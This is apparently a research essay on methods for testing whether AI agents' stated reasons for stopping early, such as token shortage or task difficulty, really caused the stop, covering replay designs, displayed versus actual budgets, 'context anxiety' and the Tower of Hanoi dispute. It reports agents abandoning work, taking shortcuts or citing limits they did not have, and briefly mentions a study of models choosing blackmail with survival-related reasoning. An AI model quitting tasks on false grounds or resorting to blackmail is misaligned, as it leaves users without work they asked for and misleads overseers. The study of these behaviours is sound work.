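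An unchanged replay can also reveal that a change did harm. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, a model proposed a different refund, and none of the five continuations succeeded. When the agent repeated its own action at the same step, three of five succeeded. Without this comparison, the change would have looked useless rather than harmful, because the original run had also failed.

Some studies omit unchanged replays. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted one document at a time from what a search agent had read, reran the rest at temperature zero, and compared each result with the original run. The typical deletion changed nothing they measured, so the reruns were probably fairly stable. They also hadn't chosen the runs for how they ended, which removes most of the regression problem. A study of early stops chooses runs by their ending, so it can't omit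 unchanged replays.

An experimenter may want to keep only runs that stop reliably. Canale and Soulis similarly kept failed runs that succeeded in at most one of five unchanged replays. Keeping runs that stop in at least four of five replays would make an effect easier to detect, but it again selects runs by outcome, so the experimenter needs new unchanged replays for the comparison. The result also applies only to stops that recur reliably.

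### Replays and fresh runs

An experimenter can start new runs instead of selecting ones that stopped. Each new run begins from the first instruction with either the original or the larger budget, assigned at random, and counts towards the result however it ends. This design estimates how much a larger budget would reduce early stopping on these tasks overall, which a company choosing a budget would want to know. Replays address the narrower question of whether more tokens would have kept the model working from the point where it stopped and gave a shortage of tokens as its reason.

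Fresh runs and replays can give very different answers. For example, 30% of fresh runs might stop early with the original budget and 24% with the larger one, because most stops have nothing to do with tokens. Replays of only the runs that cited tokens could still show a drop of 25 percentage points. A larger budget can also change a fresh run from its first step, for instance by leading the model to plan a longer route.

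Comparing only the fresh runs in which the model cites tokens doesn't give the narrower answer, because the budget affects which runs those are. The few such runs under a large budget may be unusually long, so they aren't comparable with those under a small budget.

### Where to rewind to

Suppose the agent wrote "I am running low on tokens" ten steps before it stopped. A replay that begins one step before the stop keeps that sentence in the transcript. The model may act on it even though the harness now shows 140,000 tokens left, so if the model stops again, that is only weak evidence against its stated reason.

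Macar, Bogdan and colleagues measured this kind of carry-over in *Thought Branches* (2025). They gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They cut this reasoning off after each sentence, attached it to the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each point. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the old reasoning. If reasoning that never mentions a hint can carry the hint's influence forward, a sentence that states a shortage could well do the same for the shortage.

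Deleting the sentence may not be enough, since Macar and colleagues found that models often write a removed idea again later. When they inserted sentences to discourage models from blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario, handwritten sentences had little effect, much less than sentences sampled from the model. It is therefore safer to rewind to a point before the model first mentions tokens and let it write the rest again than to edit its reasoning by hand.

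In the same blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning until sentences about the model's own survival no longer appeared. This barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Like Han and colleagues' insertions, this method tests the influence of the written reason, not of the thing the reason names.

Shah explains that rewinding a long way can make a step that had nothing to do with the outcome appear to matter, because redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome. To find such points, Shen and colleagues restarted failed coding runs from many different steps and estimated the chance of success from each, using an average of 331 continuations per run. They also asked leading models to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's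 chance of success had not fallen. The first sentence expressing worry about tokens may be an equally poor guide to where a stop became likely.

Restarting each run from just two points, right before the first mention of tokens and right before the stop, takes less compute. If the larger budget reduces stopping only from the earlier point, the model probably kept its belief about the budget because of text already in the transcript. The unchanged replays should begin with the budget that remained at each point. Shen and colleagues did this with a step limit, and repeated some restarts with the full allowance to see how much the shrinking budget mattered.

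### What to measure

The main outcome should be whether the replay eventually ends in an early stop, because an agent that makes one more call and then quits has continued only trivially. Three other measures are useful: the number of steps until the stop, the share of the required work the agent finished, and the reason it gives if it stops again. Coders label the new reasons the same way as the old ones. If an agent first cited tokens and now cites difficulty, it has given a substitute reason, and its run still counts as a stop.

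These measures can give different results. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that keep querying a source that never returns anything useful. When the experimenters doubled the stated budget, agents gave their answer at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, but succeeded no more often. On AutoLab, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues compared stopped runs with runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores and kept working. The runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, so there was often useful work left to do.

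The timing of stops is easier to study with a hazard, the chance that a run stops at a given step if it is still going:

h(t) = P(stop at step t | still working just before step t)

Suppose 20 of 100 replays stop at the first step and 16 of the remaining 80 stop at the second. Fewer replays stop at the second step, but the hazard is 20% at both. The share still working after both steps is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Replays that complete the task or reach the enforced limit also no longer count as working.

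Zheng and colleagues estimated the chance that a still-running agent stops within each 2.5% of the time budget, and found that agents tend to stop just after handing in work. On AutoLab, agents stopped within one such interval after 31.2% of the submissions that looked like wrapping up, compared with 4.6% of other submissions. A replay that begins right after a wrap-up submission is likely to stop soon whatever its budget, so the changed and unchanged replays of a run must start at the same point.

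Hazards become harder to compare after the first step. If the larger budget keeps stop-prone runs going, those runs stay in the larger-budget group and can raise its hazard at later steps, even though the budget helped. The overall stopping rate doesn't have this problem because it counts every replay.

### Comparing runs that have gone different ways

Two continuations of one run quickly diverge, so an experimenter can't line up their transcripts step by step. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a web-browsing agent could not take the action it had originally chosen. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28.1% of the time.

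*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) keeps runs closer together by replaying a changed prompt with the same random numbers that produced the original output. This requires control over the sampling process, which users of hosted models usually lack. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to token-level comparisons. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. A method that matches tokens makes option 2 more likely in the second scene, although the agent's first choice was cautious.

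Pona and colleagues compare the meaning of actions instead. Let a be the action, s the situation and y the meaning of the action, such as "cautious". Their method has three steps:

1. Use the observed meaning y to infer the random influences that could have produced it.
2. Apply those influences to the new situation s′ to predict a new meaning y′.
3. Choose an action a′ that fits this meaning, using P(a′ | y′, s′) ∝ P(y′ | s′, a′) × P(a′ | s′).

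The formula in step 3 favours actions that have the predicted meaning and that the model would ordinarily take in the new situation. In one test, Pona and colleagues altered GPT-2-XL, an early language model, to write biographies of women instead of men while trying to keep each person's profession the same. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with a token-based method.

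For an experiment on stopping, responses can be sorted by meaning into "stops early" and "continues". Calling "finish" before the walker has been ordered or offering to resume tomorrow counts as stopping early. Calling "finish" after the order has gone through does not count. Coders should apply these categories without knowing which budget a replay had.

However, the experimenter should borrow only the method's categories. Pona and colleagues designed the method to carry the observed meaning over into the new situation, so after an observed stop it would predict another. The experiment is meant to find out whether the model stops again, which requires sampling new continuations.

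### Training with pairs that differ in one piece of information

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of transcripts to teach models when to stop. In the medical version, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and the model being trained decides whether the conversation contains enough information for a diagnosis. The researchers look for a question and answer that raise the rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50%, and label the conversation that ends there "terminate". They then replace only that last exchange with one that leaves the rate below 30%, and label the result "continue".

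Both conversations in each pair have the same number of exchanges, so the model can't use that number to tell them apart. This matters because a model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as conversations grew longer, regardless of their content. A model trained on the pairs tended to stop when the decisive information arrived.

An experimenter could build test materials the same way for a model that says it stopped because it lacked some piece of information. One version of the transcript would supply that information, and the other irrelevant text of similar length. Liu and colleagues label the correct decision and train the model to make it, but the experimenter would only record what the model does.

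Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to explain its decisions, using explanations that GPT-4o had written to fit the labels. On 102 test conversations, the model trained on pairs without explanations made the right decision 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the version trained with them. The explanations helped on some other measures, but the model could evidently respond to the right information without stating a reason.

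## Token limits: what the model has, what it is shown and what it believes

A shortage of tokens is the easiest stated cause to test, because the harness can count tokens exactly and an experimenter can change the count shown to the model without changing the task. Developers have nearly run this test by accident while trying to keep their agents from quitting.

### How a model learns its budget

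The text of a conversation doesn't show how much room is left in the context window unless somebody adds that information. Some models get it from a counter, such as the feature Anthropic calls context awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, as it stood that October, the model received its total budget at the start of a conversation and an update after every tool call, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. The total was normally 200,000 tokens, but 500,000 in the enterprise version of the Claude app and 1 million for developers in a beta programme.

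A developer can also describe the budget in words. Many harnesses compact a long conversation by replacing its earlier parts with a summary to free up space. In its 2025 prompting guide, Anthropic advised developers whose harnesses do this to tell Claude, which might otherwise try to wrap up its work as it approached the limit.

Training can affect how a model acts, whether or not it has such information. Anthropic wrote that it had trained Claude to use the counter to keep working until the end. By contrast, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, note that the developer of Kimi K3 penalised the model during training for overly long runs, and suggest that this may have taught it to save tokens even when it has plenty.

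A model without a counter has to guess from the length of the conversation and the work it expects to do, and it can guess badly. Igbinedion and colleagues found that models overestimated their token use when they worried about running out and underestimated it otherwise, although the study did not vary a displayed limit.

"I am running out of tokens" can also refer to different limits. The context window covers the whole conversation, while a separate cap, called max_tokens in Anthropic's API, cuts off a single response. The model gets no information about that cap unless someone mentions it. The API returns one code when a response hits the cap, another when it fills the window, and a third when the model ends its own turn, so a log can at least be used to tell cut-offs from early stops.

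### The Cognition case

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the company adapted Devin, its software-writing agent, to the new model. Cognition called Sonnet 4.5 the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the model approached the limit, it summarised its progress and became quicker to implement fixes and close out tasks. Sometimes it also took shortcuts or left work incomplete. Cognition thought it did this because it believed it was near the end of its window, though it often had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

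The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. Its behavior also seemed to change with the number of tokens left. Early in a session, it ran many tool calls at once, and it became more cautious near the limit. It also wrote more notes to itself as the end approached, and sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

Cognition first tried to fix the early stops with forceful prompts. A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough, so the engineers added another at the end. They then switched on the beta version with a 1-million-token window but let Devin use only 200,000 tokens. Cognition reported that the model behaved normally with this setting.

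The second remedy comes close to an intervention on the model's belief, because it would change the displayed limit without changing the actual one. If a session had already used 150,000 tokens, the counter would show 50,000 left with the standard window and 850,000 with the larger one, but Cognition's cap would still let Devin use only 50,000 more. Cognition doesn't mention the counter, so this reading depends on Anthropic's documentation from the same period, which gives 1 million as the displayed total in the beta version.

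If that reading is correct, the model stopped early because of what it believed about its token budget. If it had said that it stopped because it was short of tokens, it would have been right about why it stopped, even though it was wrong about how many tokens it had.

The reminders are weaker evidence for this because an instruction to keep going might work no matter why the model had stopped, even if the cause was a hard problem or a habit of handing work back. Enlarging the window did not involve such an instruction.

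The low estimates are puzzling because a model that receives an accurate count after every tool call shouldn't need to guess. Cognition doesn't explain how it obtained them. The model may have subtracted tokens for work it still expected to do, or relied on its own sense of the conversation's length. In either case, its belief didn't come from the counter alone. The larger window could still have helped, because adding 800,000 tokens to the displayed count would outweigh a fairly large error.

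Cognition was writing about a product launch, and its post lacks several things an experiment would need. It gives no rates, so "normally" could mean that early stops disappeared or that they became too rare to bother the engineers. It also reports no control, so the sessions with the larger window may have involved different tasks, and some sessions that stopped early might have continued on a second try anyway. The engineers tried several remedies and described the ones that worked, but they don't say whether the reminders were still in the prompt when they enlarged the window.

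The two versions may have differed in more than the displayed total. The larger window was a beta feature with its own rate limits, and Anthropic could have served those requests with other settings that affect the model's behavior. Nothing in the public documentation rules this out. An experimenter could avoid this by using the 1-million-token version in every run and changing only the displayed total.

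The post also doesn't report what the model wrote when it stopped in particular sessions. It therefore supports the general claim that believing it was short of tokens made this model stop early more strongly than it supports any one stated reason. The experiment has also become harder to repeat, because Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, according to its *Context windows* as of December 2026. Partner companies that host the model set their own retirement dates.

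### Crossing the actual and displayed limits

A fuller experiment would vary the actual limit and the displayed limit separately, which gives four combinations. Suppose the agent that has to order a walker needs about 30,000 more tokens to finish the job. The experimenter restarts the run from a point before the agent first mentions tokens. The harness allows either 5,000 or 140,000 more tokens, and the counter shows either 5,000 or 140,000.

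The harness will cut off every run that really has 5,000 tokens left, which doesn't count as an early stop. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenter should count only early stops within the first 5,000 tokens after the restart, whatever the actual limit. The table gives invented rates of early stopping that each hypothesis might predict.

| Hypothesis | 140,000 left, 140,000 shown | 140,000 left, 5,000 shown | 5,000 left, 140,000 shown | 5,000 left, 5,000 shown |
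|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts on the displayed figure | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The actual limit affects the model without the display | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| The model acts on the display only if other signs agree with it | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| The model ignores the display and guesses that it is short | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Something other than tokens makes the model stop | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

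A model may notice that it is nearing its actual limit even if the limit isn't displayed, because some harnesses shorten tool results or start compacting the conversation when space runs low. If early stops depend on the actual limit, whatever limit is displayed, the experimenter should look for a leak of this kind.

The effect of the display is its average effect at the two actual limits. If p(A, D) is the rate of early stopping with A tokens left and D tokens shown, then:

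effect of display = ½ × {[p(140,000, 5,000) − p(140,000, 140,000)] + [p(5,000, 5,000) − p(5,000, 140,000)]}

Suppose the four rates, in the order of the table's columns, are 22%, 74%, 25% and 79%. The effect of the display is (52 + 54)/2 = 53 percentage points. The same calculation for the actual limit gives (3 + 5)/2 = 4 points. The interaction is 54 − 52 = 2 points. A large interaction would suggest that the model was comparing the display with other evidence, but this one is small, so the results would fit the hypothesis that the model acts on the displayed figure.

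The experimenter mainly needs the two combinations with 140,000 tokens actually left to test a stated reason. If the model stops much less often when the counter shows 140,000 than when it shows 5,000, the displayed shortage was a cause. The other combinations help a developer decide whether to enlarge the window or change the counter. Cognition's engineers compared a 200,000-token display with a 1-million-token display at an actual limit of 200,000, which covers half of the design.

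Developers can set the two limits separately on many current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a countdown of the tokens left for a whole job. This budget is advisory, so the model can exceed it. The enforced cap applies only to single responses, so the experimenter's own harness would have to enforce any limit on the whole job. An experimenter can change the budget partway through a job, which suits replays. The smallest permitted budget is 20,000 tokens, so the walker agent's low figure would have to rise from 5,000 to 20,000.

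The documentation for this feature also describes a programming mistake that makes the model see fewer tokens than it has left. Anthropic's servers subtract the tokens in the conversation from the budget. If a developer's program subtracts them too, the countdown falls too fast. After 40,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget, for example, the model might see 20,000 left when the correct figure is 60,000. In a version of the page from June 2026, Anthropic warned that this makes Claude wrap up earlier than the budget allows. The display is low in this case while the actual limit is high, so the warning agrees with the hypothesis that models act on the display, although Anthropic did not say how often this happens.

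### Checking whether the model believed the counter

The stopping rate is the same in all four combinations whether the model stops because it guesses it is short of tokens or for some unrelated reason, so the experimenter needs a manipulation check to tell the two apart. The simplest method is to copy some runs just after the changed counter appears and ask the model in the copies how many tokens it has left. The original runs continue without the question, which might draw the model's attention to the budget.

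If the counter shows 140,000 and the model answers "about 138,000", it has at least read the display. If it answers "about 6,000", the change hasn't altered what it believes, so another early stop isn't evidence against its stated reason. This check is especially important with task budgets, because Anthropic's API doesn't show developers the countdown that the model sees.

A correct answer may not be enough, because a model can repeat the displayed number and still work as if it had far fewer tokens. The habits that Cognition noticed could serve as a second check. If the model responds to a larger budget by running more tool calls at once or writing fewer notes for a later session, it is probably acting on the new figure. This check needs runs that continue for a while, so it can't cover a model that stops immediately.

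A model sometimes has good reason to distrust the counter. For example, a replayed transcript may contain forty earlier updates that show a limit of 200,000 tokens. If the experimenter changes only the final update, the budget jumps for no apparent reason. It is better to change the total in every update and leave the number of used tokens unchanged. If 195,000 tokens have been used, the final update would then show a total of 335,000 with 140,000 left, so the numbers still add up.

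Rewriting the token figures in an agent's history creates an inconsistency if the agent has already responded to the old ones. An agent that wrote "only 20,000 left, so I'll skip the tests" would now seem to have misread its counter. To avoid this, the experimenter can restart the agent from a point before it responded, or leave the history alone and insert a message that announces a larger budget. With the inserted message, other runs can receive a placebo message that confirms the old budget.

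A model may also have learned in training how large its context window normally is, so it could doubt a counter that shows a much larger number. If the harness has already cut the model off while the counter still showed plenty of room, the model has evidence that the counter is wrong. Experimenters should therefore keep notes from earlier runs out of the agent's files, since an agent that reads "session ended without warning at 200,000" has reason to doubt a display of 1 million.

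### A test of stated and enforced limits

The small 2026 experiment *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* compared a token limit that the model was told about with limits it was not told about. It used 250 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost about $20 in total. The experimenter built the test with Anthropic's coding agent to see whether the internal "desperation" signals that Anthropic had reported showed up in ordinary work.

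The model received five tasks. It had to fix three bugs, rename functions across 13 files, answer questions from eight documents, plan and write a function with tests, and write three functions from a specification. There were seven conditions:

- a control with room for 8,000 tokens of output
- an enforced cap of 800 tokens that the prompt did not mention
- an enforced cap of 250 tokens that the prompt did not mention
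- a prompt that said the model had about 500 tokens left and should be efficient, although nobody enforced this
- about 150,000 tokens of unrelated text before the task
- 15 earlier exchanges about coding
- 25 earlier exchanges about coding

Each task ran five times in every condition, for a total of 175 calls. The experimenter then ran each task five more times in three conditions, which added 75 calls.

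With the hidden cap of 250 tokens, the model didn't shorten its answers to fit. The API cut off 82% of them, and only 56% of all answers counted as correct. With the stated but unenforced budget of 500 tokens, every answer counted as correct, as in the control. The model did respond to the stated budget on the task that asked for a plan followed by code, where it made the plan 35% shorter relative to the code.

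The stated limit influenced the model's planning even though it was false, which fits the chain from actual limit to stop. The statement didn't lead the model to abandon any of the five tasks. If the runs are independent, zero failures in 50 runs means the true failure rate on these tasks is probably below about 6%.

The experiment provides less evidence about early stops, because each call required only a single answer and the model had no long job to abandon. The experimenter measured correctness and did not collect reasons for stopping. The statement also combined a number with the instruction to be efficient, and either could have shortened the plans. Testing the same instruction without a number would have helped separate the two effects.

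The stated budget was 500 tokens, while the hidden caps were 250 and 800, and the model was never told about a cap that was actually enforced. No condition combined a small actual limit with a small displayed one. Such a condition would have shown whether an accurate warning prevents cut-offs.

The scoring was generous to the capped answers because a program looked for expected patterns in the text and could count an answer as correct even if the API had cut it off. Judging from the published rates, about 28 of 50 answers under the 250-token cap were correct and about 41 were cut off, so at least 19 were both. The experimenter acknowledges this ambiguity and argues that stricter scoring would only have made the hidden cap look worse.

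The results for long conversations show that a model can do worse for reasons other than running out of room. The 150,000 tokens of unrelated text filled most of a 200,000-token window and did not reduce correctness. The 15 earlier exchanges took up much less space, yet with them the model passed the task with the written specification only 10% of the time, often because it wrote its test cases as prose when the task called for runnable code. The earlier exchanges were prepared questions and answers, and their style may have carried over into the model's answer.

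### Whether later models still do this

Anthropic's engineers found the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 when they built their own agents. As Anthropic reports in a 2026 post on harness design, compacting the conversation freed up space but didn't solve the problem. The engineers had to use context resets, in which a new agent starts with an empty window and a file of notes from the previous one.

The failure of compaction suggests that giving a model more room doesn't always change its belief that it is running out. The summary might carry forward the old agent's remarks about running low, much as a replay does when it starts too late. A reset removes those remarks, but it also removes confusing results and failed attempts, so its success doesn't show that the belief caused the early stops.

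The same post reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behaviour, and that the engineers dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, another 2026 engineering post, describes the behaviour as gone, but neither post gives a rate.

The problem may have gone away because Opus 4.5 was better trained or because it wasn't shown the counter. According to Anthropic's current documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have context awareness and receive the counter. If this was already true when the engineers tested Opus 4.5, they changed the model and removed the counter at the same time. Giving Opus 4.5 a counter in the same harness would have separated the two explanations.

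Anthropic's later guidance, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, says that in very long sessions this 2026 model can occasionally suggest a new session, offer to hand over its work or cut the work down. It does this most often when the harness shows it a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown if they can, and otherwise to tell the model that it has ample context and shouldn't stop because of limits.

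That is a report of experience, with no published comparison of runs with and without a countdown. Harnesses that show a countdown may also run longer jobs. But hiding the countdown is easy, and anyone with a suitable harness could randomly assign runs to show or hide it. The effect of the suggested reassurance would be harder to interpret, because the reassurance changes the stated budget and also tells the model to continue.

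Early stopping still occurs in the newest models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, as of December 2026, lists "finishing long tasks" among the matters that need attention with Claude Fable 5.2, and "early stopping in long agent prompts" for Claude Haiku 5.5. Neither entry gives a cause, and the fact that earlier models had context anxiety isn't enough to attribute these stops to it.

A model may also stop because its budget really is too small. Anthropic's June 2026 page on task budgets warns that a model given 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding may decline the job, do a much smaller version of it, or stop with a partial result. Anthropic advises developers to try raising the budget first when a model stops unexpectedly. Raising the budget is a rough form of the test, and a proper one would also rerun the same jobs with the old budget.

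### Agents that can see and manage their budget

Devoto and colleagues at NVIDIA studied agents that could manage their own context. The agents saw a live indicator of how full the context was, received a warning near the limit, and could compact the conversation by replacing parts they chose with a summary.

Four models worked on 90 reading-heavy questions about US government finances and on 22 machine-learning competitions, with context budgets ranging from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In one comparison with a 32,000-token budget, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% on the finance questions when the harness compacted its context automatically at 80% of the budget, and 56% when the model could compact at will.

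Claude Opus 5.5 used this ability in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other three models. Devoto and colleagues followed each run with a 64,000-token budget from its first warning. Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its answer, while the other models mostly compacted the conversation and continued. At small budgets, Opus 5.5 also scored lower than it did with automatic compaction.

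This is probably the best published evidence that a current model still wraps up when it is shown that space is short. The window was nearly full, but the model could have made room and continued. Some of its answers may have been complete, so the share of runs that ended after a warning doesn't measure how often it stopped early. Devoto and colleagues also changed the actual and displayed budgets together. They did not send the warning to agents with plenty of room, or withhold it from agents that were nearly out, so their results don't show how much of the wrapping up the warning itself caused.

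They use "context anxiety" differently, to mean compacting the conversation long before it is necessary. The agents normally had an instruction to consider compacting only at 85% of the budget. Without it, Kimi K3's typical first compaction moved from about 84% of a 128,000-token budget to 29%. Opus 5.5, which had hardly ever compacted with the instruction, compacted at 16% without it. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction, while the other two models showed no comparable loss.

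Compacting early isn't stopping early, because the agent keeps working. It also may not mean that the agent believes it is running out of space. The indicator showed Opus 5.5 that 84% of its budget was still free, and a model can have other reasons to keep its context short, including a habit from training. An experimenter could test this by changing only the indicator. If a model compacts at 20,000 tokens whether the indicator shows 16% or 2% used, it is probably following a habit about length rather than acting on a belief that space is running out.

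## Claims that the task is too hard or impossible

A model's claim that a task is "too hard" can mean that it has not found a way to solve the problem, that the answer would be too long to write out, or that no solution exists. Difficulty and length usually increase together, so an experimenter has to vary them separately to test whether either one made the model stop.

Most of the evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve. A program can generate every move from a short rule, so adding disks makes the answer much longer but hardly any harder to work out. Language models are less reliable than such a program and can fail at a long answer even if each step is easy.

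### Changing difficulty, length or the estimate alone

The number of tokens in a full answer is roughly:

L = k × (2ⁿ − 1)

Here k is the number of tokens per move, which depends on the format the prompt asks for and how the model splits text into tokens. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, counted about 10 tokens for a move written as three numbers in brackets. Igbinedion and colleagues asked for sentences like "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C", which take about 13 tokens on most models and 25 on Claude. A ten-disk solution therefore needs from 10,000 to 26,000 tokens, depending on the format and model. An experimenter can shorten the answer without changing the puzzle by switching to a more compact format.

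A shorter answer also gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all T tokens are right with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 tokens and p = 0.9999, that is about 37%. A compact format could therefore improve accuracy without affecting the decision to stop, so the experimenter should record stopping and correctness separately.

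A task can be made harder without making its answer longer. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each of several versions. With four seats in the boat, the model reliably got 100 pairs across, which can take up to 200 crossings. The version with five pairs and three seats needs far fewer crossings, but it had the lowest success rate and used the most tokens. If a model gave up on the five pairs but finished the hundred, the length of the answer could not be why it stopped.

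The experimenter could change only the model's estimate by adding a true sentence to the prompt, such as "A full answer takes about 13,000 tokens, and you have 60,000." Other runs would get a placebo sentence of similar length that repeats one of the rules. The experimenter could also ask copies of the model, before they start, how long they expect the answer to be. The puzzle and the required output would be the same in every run.

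### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to reason less, though most of their token allowance was unused. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a limit on how well the models' reasoning scales, though early stopping could also explain some of it.

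Lawsen argued, in a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, that the models were declining to write out answers they understood. The reply quotes an output from someone else's replication attempt: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." The stated reason for stopping early is the length of the answer.

Lawsen then shortened the required answer. The new prompt set a puzzle with 15 disks and asked for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the moves. A full list would have 32,767 moves and take about 330,000 tokens, far more than the models could write, while the functions took fewer than 5,000. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, but gives no success rates and acknowledges running too few trials for a strong statistical result.

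Writing a program that solves the puzzle is a different task from listing the moves. A model can write the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi from memory, and in a later version of their paper Shojaee and colleagues point out that such programs are probably in the training data. Writing one doesn't show that the model could have carried out 255 moves without a mistake. They had also tried putting the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The required list was as long as before, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. Not knowing the method was therefore probably not the cause of the failures.

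The position of the first mistake is a more serious problem for Lawsen's account. A model that stops because its list is getting too long should leave a list that is correct up to the point where it stops. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within the first 100 or so of 1,023. At 10 tokens a move, the first error came within about 1,000 tokens of the start of the list. Trying to keep the answer short doesn't explain these errors unless it also made the models less accurate.

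In the revised version, Lawsen accepts that the failures began well before the models reached any limit, and calculates that a 64,000-token allowance has room for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen now attributes the failures to limits the models perceived, and suggests that they judge their own capacity badly. This is a claim about what the models believed, which neither Lawsen nor Shojaee and colleagues measured.

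One result suggests that the size of the job mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but its first error with twelve came before move 50. The shortest twelve-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the ten-disk puzzle, so the model failed earlier on an opening that was no harder. If it had made random errors at a steady rate, the first should have come at about the same point in both puzzles. The longer job may have made the model less careful, or the model may have planned the two puzzles differently and not followed the shortest solution. The comparison comes from one model, but it would be easy to repeat with more runs.

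Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation in another way. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks, asked for only the next few moves, and then started a new prompt from the resulting position. Each answer was short, but the success rate still dropped at around eight disks. The model also used fewer tokens per request at that point, which they interpret as the model implicitly recognising that the task was beyond it. When they had two copies of the model take turns, results were worse from four disks on. The copies often made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

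These results make it unlikely that the length of a single answer caused all the failures. However, working in steps may have made the puzzle slightly harder as well as shortening each answer. At each new prompt, the model has to work out again where it is in the solution from the position of the disks, whereas a model that writes the whole list can keep track as it goes.

Lawsen, Shojaee and colleagues, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues all compared success rates in fresh runs. To test the sentence Lawsen quotes, an experimenter would have to collect runs in which a model said it was stopping to avoid a long answer, restart them from a point before that remark, and ask for a more compact list. If the models then finished the list, even with mistakes, the length of the answer was a cause of the stop.

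### How often models cite the length of the answer

Igbinedion and colleagues, at MIT, measured how often models give this kind of reason. They gave six models from 2025 a set of 270 Tower of Hanoi problems, with 30 for each of nine disk counts between two and twelve. The prompt required the complete list of moves, one to a line. They collected 1,585 answers after losing some to API errors. They then used the judge models' labels to divide the failures into attempts that went wrong and cases where the model gave up and cited its limits.

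The shares varied widely. The table also gives each model's output cap and the length of a full twelve-disk answer, calculated from the published number of tokens per move.

| Model | Failures that were abandonments citing limits | Output cap, in tokens | Tokens to list 12-disk solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
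| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | about 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | about 53,000 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that led Cognition to coin "context anxiety", rarely gave up this way in these tests. Igbinedion and colleagues use the term for any worry about fitting the answer in, even when the model goes on to solve the puzzle.

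They state that every problem fitted within the models' token limits, but their own figures contradict this for the two Claude models. Neither could have written out the answer for twelve disks, so any statement from either model that it couldn't was correct. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking could have written it out with only about 7,000 tokens to spare, which is tight if reasoning counts towards the limit.

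These cases don't account for most of Sonnet 3.7's abandonments. Based on the published accuracies, about 35% of its failures were on twelve-disk problems. Even if it abandoned all of those for a good reason, roughly 59% of its other failures would still be abandonments in which it cited limits. This estimate is rough because the accuracies look odd. Sonnet 4.5 is listed as solving 2% of the twelve-disk problems, but its cap should have made solving any of them impossible, and one success in 30 would be 3%, not 2%.

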